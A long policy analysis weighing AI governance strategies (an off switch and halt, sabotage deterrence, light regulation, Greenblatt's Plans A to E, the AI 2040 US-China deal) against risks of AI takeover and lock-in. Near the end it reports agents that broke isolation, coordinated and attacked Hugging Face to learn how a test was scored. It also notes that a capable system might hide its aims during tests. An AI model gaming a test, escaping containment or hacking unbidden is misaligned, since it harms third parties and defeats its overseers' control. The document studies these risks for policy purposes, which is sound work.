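They rated each one on four dangers, including loss of control, where AI disempowers humanity, and lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship.

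| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher concluded that every scenario except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the paper repeated this judgement and added that the United States would not keep its advantage even if it won the race, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

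The ranking depends on Barnett and Scher's stated assumptions that alignment is a hard technical problem that may take decades to solve, that dangerous AI will arrive within years or decades, and that defences against threats such as biological weapons will often fail. Their conclusion is therefore close to the bottom row of the earlier table. A reader who thinks alignment is easy would lower the "high" ratings for loss of control, and the halt would then lose much of its advantage.

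The four columns also deserve different weights. A war that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it, unlike extinction. Someone concerned only with existential risk should give most weight to loss of control and lock-in. By that standard, the threat of sabotage looks better than a light-touch approach despite the greater danger of war, unless the war might end civilisation.

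A more serious problem is that the ratings are for a successful halt. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt among its disadvantages, but they don't raise any of its four risk ratings to account for it. A government has to compare the other scenarios with an attempt at a halt, which might fail.

Cooperative development has no row of its own either. A government could require licences, independent tests and inspectors without racing or stopping. Barnett and Scher discuss an agreement of this kind as one way the light-touch scenario might end, but object that nobody can yet write a rule that permits progress and forbids misaligned AI, because current methods cannot reliably detect misalignment. This is a good objection to relying on such rules for superintelligence, but it is less persuasive against using them on today's systems while countries prepare something stronger.

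### Building the ability to halt first

Barnett and Scher want a halt that could last for decades, but they accept that governments are not ready to agree to one. So they first ask for an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Officials would need to know where the advanced chips are and check what they are being used for. They would also need rules about which activities must stop, and a clear chain of command. The switch could have several levels, from shutting down one escaped system, to a pause of several months, to a long moratorium.

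The main argument for starting now is that political opinion can change faster than anyone can build the capacity to enforce a halt. Suppose a disaster persuades governments to stop AI, but they then need two years to find the chips and train inspectors. If the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold in those two years. A clear warning may also never come, as MIRI points out, so countries might have to act on weaker evidence.

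People can support an off switch without expecting superintelligence to kill everyone. The monitoring it requires would also help stop terrorists from using AI and give governments a way to respond if someone stole a dangerous model. An early version of the off switch could be national. If the United States had a long lead over China, it could pause its own companies first and use the time to negotiate. Such a pause would be a sacrifice, so other governments would have reason to believe it was sincere. If the American lead were short, the two countries would need to pause together.

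A government or a small group could use the switch to shut down rivals and keep the most powerful AI for itself. Barnett and Scher propose reducing this lock-in risk through shared control and a treaty with the same obligations for every member. They still rate the risk as medium, although MIRI later called it relatively low if countries build the switch together. The later rating seems too optimistic until someone has shown who would control the switch and how others could stop them from misusing it.

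Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but these precedents are only partly encouraging. Neither technology offered economic and military benefits on the scale that AI probably will before development has to stop. Improvements in algorithms could also let developers build dangerous AI with fewer chips, which would make a switch based on large data centres less effective every year. This is another reason to build the switch early.

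### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using rivalry between countries to restrain AI development, an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They preferred this to a hands-off policy, a moratorium or a monopoly held by one country.

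*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, so those rivals could not rely on its promises of peaceful use. They would also have the means to stop the country from building it, because leading AI projects need data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most companies have poor security, and a few suppliers make the best chips. Countries will therefore be tempted to attack AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. MAIM is meant to make those attacks more predictable, through agreed warnings and a ladder of responses that starts with minor disruption.

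In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford doubts that this would work as nuclear deterrence does. He explains that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and everyone knows what would follow, while a training run that goes slightly too far is much harder to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a useful red line is the moment when a large number of AIs begin designing their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no cyberattack has yet brought down the US power grid.

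The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone can see when the lights go out, but a country might not know that its rival had automated AI research. Sabotage can stop a dangerous project only if:

time to notice + time to act < time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage

If spies need three months to notice and saboteurs need two months to act, the threat of sabotage works against a project that needs six months but not one that needs four. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the last step could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that countries could agree on earlier red lines. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any such plan assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can both detect and interrupt before it is too late.

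Another objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, note that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some countries might try, but argue that the threat would still slow them by making them spend money on protection. They argue that it would also expose those countries' intentions, since a government that refused to negotiate and moved its data centres into bunkers would not look peaceful.

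That protection could make the world more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing AI models, yet poor enough for rival governments to spy and break in.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They are right that a race without agreed warnings could be worse, but this shows only that deterrence is better than an uncontrolled race. A verified slowdown would avoid much of the danger of attacks on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently. Two countries that had stopped threatening each other could still build a misaligned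 AI for commercial reasons.

Supporters of deterrence and of the off switch nevertheless want many of the same tools. Hendrycks and Khoja think that inspections and chip tracking could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Barnett and Scher think that deterrence would be more stable if countries could watch one another's projects closely, and that this arrangement would begin to resemble an off switch. Methods for checking compliance are therefore useful whether governments start with threats or with a treaty.

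### The case for lighter regulation

Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration would avoid giving governments so much power, because it favours defences that work without a central authority. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out that several AI projects may spread power more evenly than a single national one. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that a light-touch approach brings economic benefits quickly and gives China less reason to feel threatened.

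Defenders of lighter regulation can also argue that officials do not know how to measure alignment, so detailed rules might burden careful companies, miss the real dangers and give the public false confidence. Barnett and Scher agree that nobody can reliably identify a misaligned AI, but they conclude that developers should stop, not that governments should hold back. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a mistake could do. Avoiding premature rules and correcting problems as they appear makes sense if the harm would be temporary, but there may be no chance to correct a mistake that could cause extinction.

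The evidence on misuse is mixed. Almost all the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen were preventable, which supports Buterin, but biological weapons are harder to defend against. Defences also do little to stop a company from losing control of a superintelligence.

Buterin's own fallback, a drastic cut in the world's computing power, would require governments to know where the chips are and have the authority to turn them off. So even supporters of light regulation have a reason to build most of an off switch, though not to use it yet.

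### What is known about alignment difficulty

Much of this dispute would disappear if people knew how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Two Anthropic publications from 2026 show that the evidence is far from settling this question.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

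This is encouraging because alignment methods must work in situations that developers did not foresee. But Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

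The two findings are compatible, because a good method can carry over to new situations even if most methods do not. Kutasov and colleagues found examples of both kinds. Together, the findings suggest that developers have to choose their training methods carefully, which fits easy or moderate alignment difficulty better than the view that alignment will happen without deliberate effort.

They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The experiments used models that people could still test and understand, but a much more capable system might hide its aims during tests. Lindsey's statement is also a summary of a team's experience rather than a measurement of difficulty. If alignment is very hard, methods like those of Kutasov and colleagues could still work well on today's models and fail later.

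A calculation with invented figures shows how little such evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts with the probabilities in the table below and guesses how likely each finding would be at each level of difficulty.

| | Easy | Moderate | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the encouraging finding | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Probability after the encouraging finding | 38% | 47% | 16% |
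| Chance of the discouraging finding | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Probability after both findings | 25% | 54% | 21% |

After both findings, the person's view is almost the same as it was at the start. Stronger evidence would have to come from tests whose results differ sharply between the levels of difficulty. One such test is whether developers can detect a model that someone has deliberately trained to hide its aims. Barnett and Scher suggest testing easier versions of the problem. For example, if developers cannot make a model reliably refuse harmful requests, they will probably struggle to give it more complicated goals.

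### Choosing when the difficulty is unknown

A government does not know which row of the table of strategies applies to it, so it should weigh the results across all of them. The figures below, again invented, show the risk of existential catastrophe if AI is less than five years away. The attempted moratorium has a 40 per cent chance of working, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. If it fails, the risk is 25 per cent when alignment is easy, 50 per cent when it is moderate and 95 per cent when it is very hard.

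| Strategy | Easy | Moderate | Very hard | Average, weighted 30:50:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 10% | 40% | 90% | 41% |
| Strategic advantage | 15% | 35% | 90% | 40% |
| Attempted moratorium | 17% | 32% | 59% | 33% |

The attempted moratorium has the lowest average risk even though it is the worst choice if alignment is easy. It reduces risk in the worst case by much more than it increases risk in the best case, so someone who thinks alignment will probably be manageable can still support a moratorium.

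The result depends heavily on the moratorium's chance of success. If that chance falls below about 25 per cent, strategic advantage becomes slightly better than attempting a moratorium. The result also depends on how difficult alignment is expected to be. Someone who gives easy alignment an 80 per cent chance, moderate 15 per cent and very hard 5 per cent should prefer cooperative development, which carries a risk of 18.5 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for the attempted moratorium. None of these figures comes from evidence, but they show that the two sides need to argue about how likely the worst case is and how likely governments are to make a halt work.

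A government can also put off choosing a single strategy. It could begin with cooperative rules, build an off switch and announce which test results would lead it to seek a halt. When no theory of victory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis recommends this kind of flexibility by favouring work that supports several. But decisive evidence may arrive late or not at all, so the government should also set a date by which developers must show that continuing is safe.

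### What each strategy needs from the five sample options

| Option | Cooperative development | Strategic advantage | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Gives companies safer methods | Essential, because one failure could be fatal | Makes it possible to resume safely |
| Verified international slowdown | Gives defences time to spread | Conflicts with racing, unless rivals stop too | An early form of the strategy |
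| Defensive technology | The main source of safety | Protects the project and the public | Protects people from AI that already exists |
| Training new researchers | Supplies regulators and auditors | Supplies the project's safety staff | Supplies inspectors and alignment researchers |
| Methods for checking compliance | Let outsiders inspect companies | Show how far ahead the project is | Essential for enforcement |

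Alignment research and compliance checking are useful under all three strategies and essential under at least one, so the foundation should favour them while the difficulty of alignment is unknown. Within alignment research, it could pay for experiments that would show whether alignment is moderately or very difficult, since many existing projects only test whether a method works on current models.

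A donor who expects easy alignment and several competing developers should give a larger share to defensive technology, while one who expects alignment to be very hard should give more to a slowdown. The government could use its year to start a register of advanced chips and give a named official the legal power to stop a dangerous training run. It could then hold a drill with the companies to find out how long a shutdown would take.

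## Choosing a plan by the political will available

A government that thinks a halt would be safest may still fail to get one because other countries, voters or its own companies refuse. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, therefore asked what people should do at each level of political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up to lower the risk. He is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

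### Five levels of political will

More political will usually brings more lead time, which is how long a developer or country can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Make a concentrated effort on safety |
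| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on alignment, then quickly hand over to AI |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unwilling company | Little or none | Spend limited computing power on precautions and get safety research out of AI |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Handing over to AI means letting AI systems take charge of making their successors safe. Under Plan C the handover would be rushed and might be "janky". Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

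Hardly anyone gets to pick one of these plans. A researcher at a company that refuses to slow down is working under Plan D, even if they would prefer a treaty. They can still choose whether to make the best of Plan D or try to move the world to a better plan.

### Adding up the risk

The total takeover risk is the average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by each plan's probability. The 7 and 75 per cent in this table are Greenblatt's, and the other inputs are invented.

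| Plan | Probability | Risk under the plan | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | 15% | 15% | 2.25 points |
| C | 25% | 25% | 6.25 points |
| D | 35% | 45% | 15.75 points |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **39.6 points** |

Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 0.75 − 0.07, or 0.68 points, whatever the other figures are. In this example, moving a point from E to D lowers it by only 0.30 points, and moving a point from D to C lowers it by only 0.20.

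Improving a plan that is already likely can do more good. If researchers cut the risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45 to 40.5 per cent, the total risk would fall by 1.6 percentage points. A political campaign would have to move 2.3 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A to match that. Cutting the risk under Plan A by a tenth would lower the total by less than 0.04 points, because Plan A is unlikely and already fairly safe.

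Based on his own estimates of each plan's probability and risk, Greenblatt recommended that people work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Plan E contributes almost as much risk as Plan D in the example, but better safety methods would not help under Plan E because nobody would use them.

Technical progress also changes the value of political work. Once the risk under Plan D has fallen to 40.5 per cent, moving a point from E to D is worth 0.35 instead of 0.30, while moving a point from D to C is worth 0.16 instead of 0.20. Getting a reckless company to do something therefore becomes more important relative to getting a reluctant one to do a lot.

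The figure of 0.68 assumes that a world pushed into Plan A would be as safe as one that adopted it without a push. Governments might adopt Plan A only after a terrifying accident, which would suggest that alignment is hard. Or they might adopt it because they are unusually competent, which would make the world safer under any plan. A campaign that changed neither the difficulty of alignment nor the competence of governments could therefore be worth more or less than the figure implies. The figure also covers only AI takeover, so anyone worried about war or dictatorship would need to add those risks separately.

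### AI 2040, a plan for a great deal of political will

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, works out a plan of this kind year by year. It is presented as a recommendation, unlike the earlier *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. Greenblatt is one of the six authors named in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, but the plan letters in the scenario have different meanings from his.

| Letter | Greenblatt in 2025 | *AI 2040* |
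|---|---|---|
| S | Not used | Stop developing new AI, but keep using existing systems |
| A | International cooperation for about 10 years | A verified deal between the United States and China to slow down |
| B | The US government secures 1 to 3 years | The United States uses up its lead on safety and also holds China back, perhaps by sabotage |
| C | The leading company uses its lead of 2 to 9 months | The United States regulates, but only as far as it can without losing its lead |
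| D | A small team does what it can | Companies race as fast as possible |
| E | Almost no effort | Not used |

To avoid confusion, "the deal" below means Plan A in *AI 2040*, and "the shutdown" means Plan S.

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election. The United States and China reach the deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections. They then let AI improve at roughly its historical pace and forbid companies from using AI to automate AI research at full speed. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

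Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July:

- buy time, by banning runaway self-improvement;
- publish everything about how companies train their AIs, except the finished models themselves;
- let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has a monopoly;
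- make the build-up of computing power reversible, by destroying the new chips if the deal collapses.

Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs by the mid-2030s, with a "citizens' dividend" replacing lost wages. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even with the deal, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thought the most likely cause was regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years, when they had the least experience.

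### How each side would check on the other

The United States and China do not trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, sets out three steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. This is easier because there are few chip suppliers and the data centres are large, and sales records would help to trace chips kept elsewhere. The scenario estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them.

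Monitoring devices for these data centres are not yet available on the scale required. Kokotajlo guessed that developing and making the first ones would cost less than $10 billion and take 6 to 18 months in a crash programme. After that, monitoring might add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Until the devices are ready, inspectors could visit and touch the chips to confirm that they are cold. This requires no new technology, but the chips would have to stay off and could do no useful work. Kits that let a data centre serve customers but not train large models would be a much cheaper stopgap.

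A country could still hide the last 1.5 per cent of its chips. The authors calculated that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo told those who think it would be faster that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more chips could do it in a few months, so the present race must be even more dangerous than he believes.

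This is a strong reason to fear having no deal, but it does not show that the deal would hold. Under the deal, the large projects deliberately go slowly, which makes them easier for a secret project to overtake. Kokotajlo answers that the open projects could speed up enough to stay ahead, but that would use up some of the time the deal was supposed to provide.

### Shutting down instead

Some people would rather stop progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation developers may use to train an AI. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

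Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that it would eventually break down. Alexander's precedents are the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty. The START treaties are a weak example of this, though, since they lasted well beyond the ten years the deal needs.

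Kokotajlo also worried that if the world stopped AI development completely, a secret project would eventually overtake it, and that people would lose most of AI's benefits. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable than the deal. The two proposals have much in common until the 2030s, since both need a register of chips, inspectors and a way to stop large training runs. These are also the main parts of MIRI's off switch.

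### What if the deal broke down?

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, examines how fast AI would progress if the deal collapsed. The deal restrains software while companies go on building data centres, so the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The scenario estimates that every tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

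The proposed answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips in American data centres would need regular codes from China to keep working, and those in Chinese data centres would need codes from the United States. Each country might also build its new data centres where the other could seize or destroy them without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo suggested Mongolia for the American data centres and Canada for the Chinese ones.

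Davidson doubted that either country would detect cheating and act on it within days, but he worried most that they would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. Here, the same expectation would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centres, because it would then lose its own. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggested that AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that broke the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This might make the threat believable, but it is uncomfortably close to the automatic retaliation in Critch and Tsimerman's example of how AI could start a world war.

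*Plan A by AI 2040* objects that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, because how much people know about aligning AI may matter more. Even if a deal collapsed after several years, people would have learned more by then. Davidson himself wrote that the extra speed hardly matters to someone who already thinks disaster is almost certain.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented figures, suppose the risk is 10 per cent if the deal holds and 60 per cent if it breaks down. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 40 per cent should want the deal as long as its chance of breaking down is below 60 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 20 per cent should want it only if that chance is below 20 per cent.

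Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. If such an agreement failed, a race would restart with much less computing power. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and it may produce AIs whose reasoning people cannot read. He was unsure which approach was safer, but leaned towards beginning with software because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. His preference seems right while nobody knows whether either side would carry out its threat. The same concern applies to a shutdown that lets companies keep building data centres for existing AIs.

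### Who would hold the power?

Some critics believe the deal would create a powerful global regulator. Kokotajlo replied that each country would regulate its own companies. In his view, the deal would spread power more widely than a race would, because under it a rival six months behind could still catch up. Published training records would also make it hard for a chief executive or a president to give AIs secret loyalties.

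These are good answers to the fear that one company or country will race ahead, but weaker answers to the fear that governments will misuse AI together. In one of the team's own war games, people aligned AI, but the US president became a dictator and agreed with China's leader to divide the world between them. Davidson raised a different concern, that the proposed deal would bring China much closer to the United States in computing power and software, so if it failed, China would have a better chance of winning the race that followed.

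The deal depends heavily on openness, which *Total research transparency would be nice* calls its "beating heart", because the countries would decide what to regulate based on what they saw of one another's research. Kokotajlo thought openness was probably the part least likely to happen, and some of his co-authors considered ordinary auditing good enough. In another war game, players limited computing power without requiring openness. They made little progress on alignment over several years, a new US administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is weak evidence, because there were only a few games and the people who proposed the plan ran them, but it suggests that a watered-down deal might not bring most of the benefits.

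### Would governments agree to it?

The authors put the probability of the deal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Axios' *First look* listed obstacles including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI progress and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

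China has one clear reason to agree to a slowdown: it is losing the race, and a slowdown would help it catch up. But Kokotajlo thought its leaders probably didn't take loss of control seriously yet and believed time was on their side. He guessed the United States would be harder to persuade, since it is ahead. Smuggling could also wreck an agreement that both countries wanted, because China cannot prove it isn't secretly using smuggled chips if it doesn't know where they are.

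The researcher Richard Ngo argued that domestic politics might influence AI policy more than rivalry with China does, and Kokotajlo largely agreed. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, partly because China would take the request more seriously. He suggests, among other things, making companies spend 80 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 20 per cent on research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. It would also slow China, because Chinese developers copy much of what American companies do.

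A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a US president who believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. The reader argued that Prohibition showed American politics can produce drastic measures, and that taking over the companies would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated treaty. A takeover would also give the government control of the strongest AI, which the deal is meant to avoid.

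The team's roughly 100 war games, most of which began without a deal, are the best evidence that governments might change their minds. In many of them, though not the majority, the United States and China suddenly agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped. Alexander bases the case for publishing the plan now on Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future.

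The crisis may come earlier than the scenario assumes. The deal begins in 2029, but by November 2026 Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the scenario, expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. A crash programme that began in January 2027 would deliver the first monitoring devices between July 2027 and July 2028.

### How much political will exists in December 2026

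The July attack on Hugging Face began during a cybersecurity test. According to early accounts, OpenAI's agents were looking for the test answers. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Kokotajlo pointed out that AIs had cheated before, and had hacked systems when told to, but that this time they combined the two without being told to.

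OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is encouraging for Plans C and D, which depend on company staff, and the tools would also help Plan A. The timing doesn't prove that the attack prompted the letter.

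Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he proposed legislation with five main parts:

- compulsory risk assessments;
- testing by outsiders;
- independent evaluators working inside each company;
- a government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

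The short wait would apply each time. If four such models separate today's AI from superintelligence, which is only a guess, the waits would total eight to twelve months. That is about as long as the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, and longer than the few months that Bostrom thinks the leading company has. The United States could therefore use up its whole lead unless Chinese developers waited too.

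Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. This is a fair concern about compulsory assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing about the wait, which would hurt whichever company was ahead the most.

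People show political will by what they give up, and so far they have given up little. The clearest sacrifice is OpenAI's two-week pause after the attack, but it covered only part of one company's training and was far shorter than the two months at the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. A chief executive who supports a general call for a slowdown gives up almost nothing until a law follows. The world therefore seems to be somewhere between Plan D and Plan C, and proposals under discussion could move it towards Plan B.

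That could change quickly. Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration, which once treated AI regulation as harmful but later ordered a Claude model's deployment stopped because it feared users could get around the safeguards. Stopping one product is much easier than slowing an industry, though, and the adviser's reaction in December does not suggest the White House is ready to slow this one.

### Does planning for little political will help to bring it about?

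*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* describes how safety methods with a low alignment tax may give people an excuse to call for developing AI as fast as possible. A company might point to its small safety team as proof that it doesn't need to slow down. Governments might decide that a treaty is hopeless because even safety researchers are planning for a world without one.

With the invented figures from earlier, research that cuts the risk under Plan D by a tenth lowers the total risk by 1.6 points. To cancel that benefit, complacency would have to move about 10 points of probability from Plan C to Plan D, a large shift. But if the research cut the risk by only a hundredth, a shift of less than one point would be enough. Complacency is therefore most dangerous when a method makes people feel much safer but reduces the risk only slightly.

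Ambitious plans can also lower expectations of what is politically possible. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Ngo had criticised *AI 2040* for conceding too much by assuming that the United States won't regulate AI unless China does. Many Americans already want heavy regulation whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo also said that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are poor at predicting what will be possible in a few years, and that talking about an option can help make it possible.

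People can prepare for low political will without giving up on getting more. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors wrote that the scenario's alignment roadmap assumes Plan C, with much less lead time than the deal would provide. Researchers could follow such a roadmap in a hurry and still use the results if governments later gave them ten years. They can also limit complacency by saying how much risk would remain. In the invented example, a team that cuts Plan D's risk by a tenth should tell its company's leaders that there is still a 40 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

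### Preparing the five sample options for more or less political will

| Option | Useful with little political will | Useful with a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Cheap methods that a small team can use within months | Years of work on AI that people can understand or prove safe |
| Verified international slowdown | Domestic limits, and a draft agreement ready for a crisis | Negotiating the agreement and keeping it going |
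| Defensive technology | Protection from AI that careless companies release | Protection from terrorists while capable AI spreads around the world |
| Training new researchers | People who will join AI companies' safety teams | Inspectors, regulators and negotiators |
| Methods for checking compliance | Working prototypes | Monitoring devices in every large data centre |

The foundation should put the largest share of its $100 million into alignment methods that companies would use even in a race, since they are in one now. It can't pay for the monitoring system that Kokotajlo described, but it could fund prototypes of the devices and of the kits that block large training runs. These prototypes would shorten the delay of 6 to 18 months that governments would otherwise face after deciding to act.

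The government could announce that it may later require such devices in new data centres. Kokotajlo thought this might be enough to get some companies to start developing the devices. The announcement would take ministers little time, and they could spend the rest of the year on domestic limits that do not depend on China's agreement.
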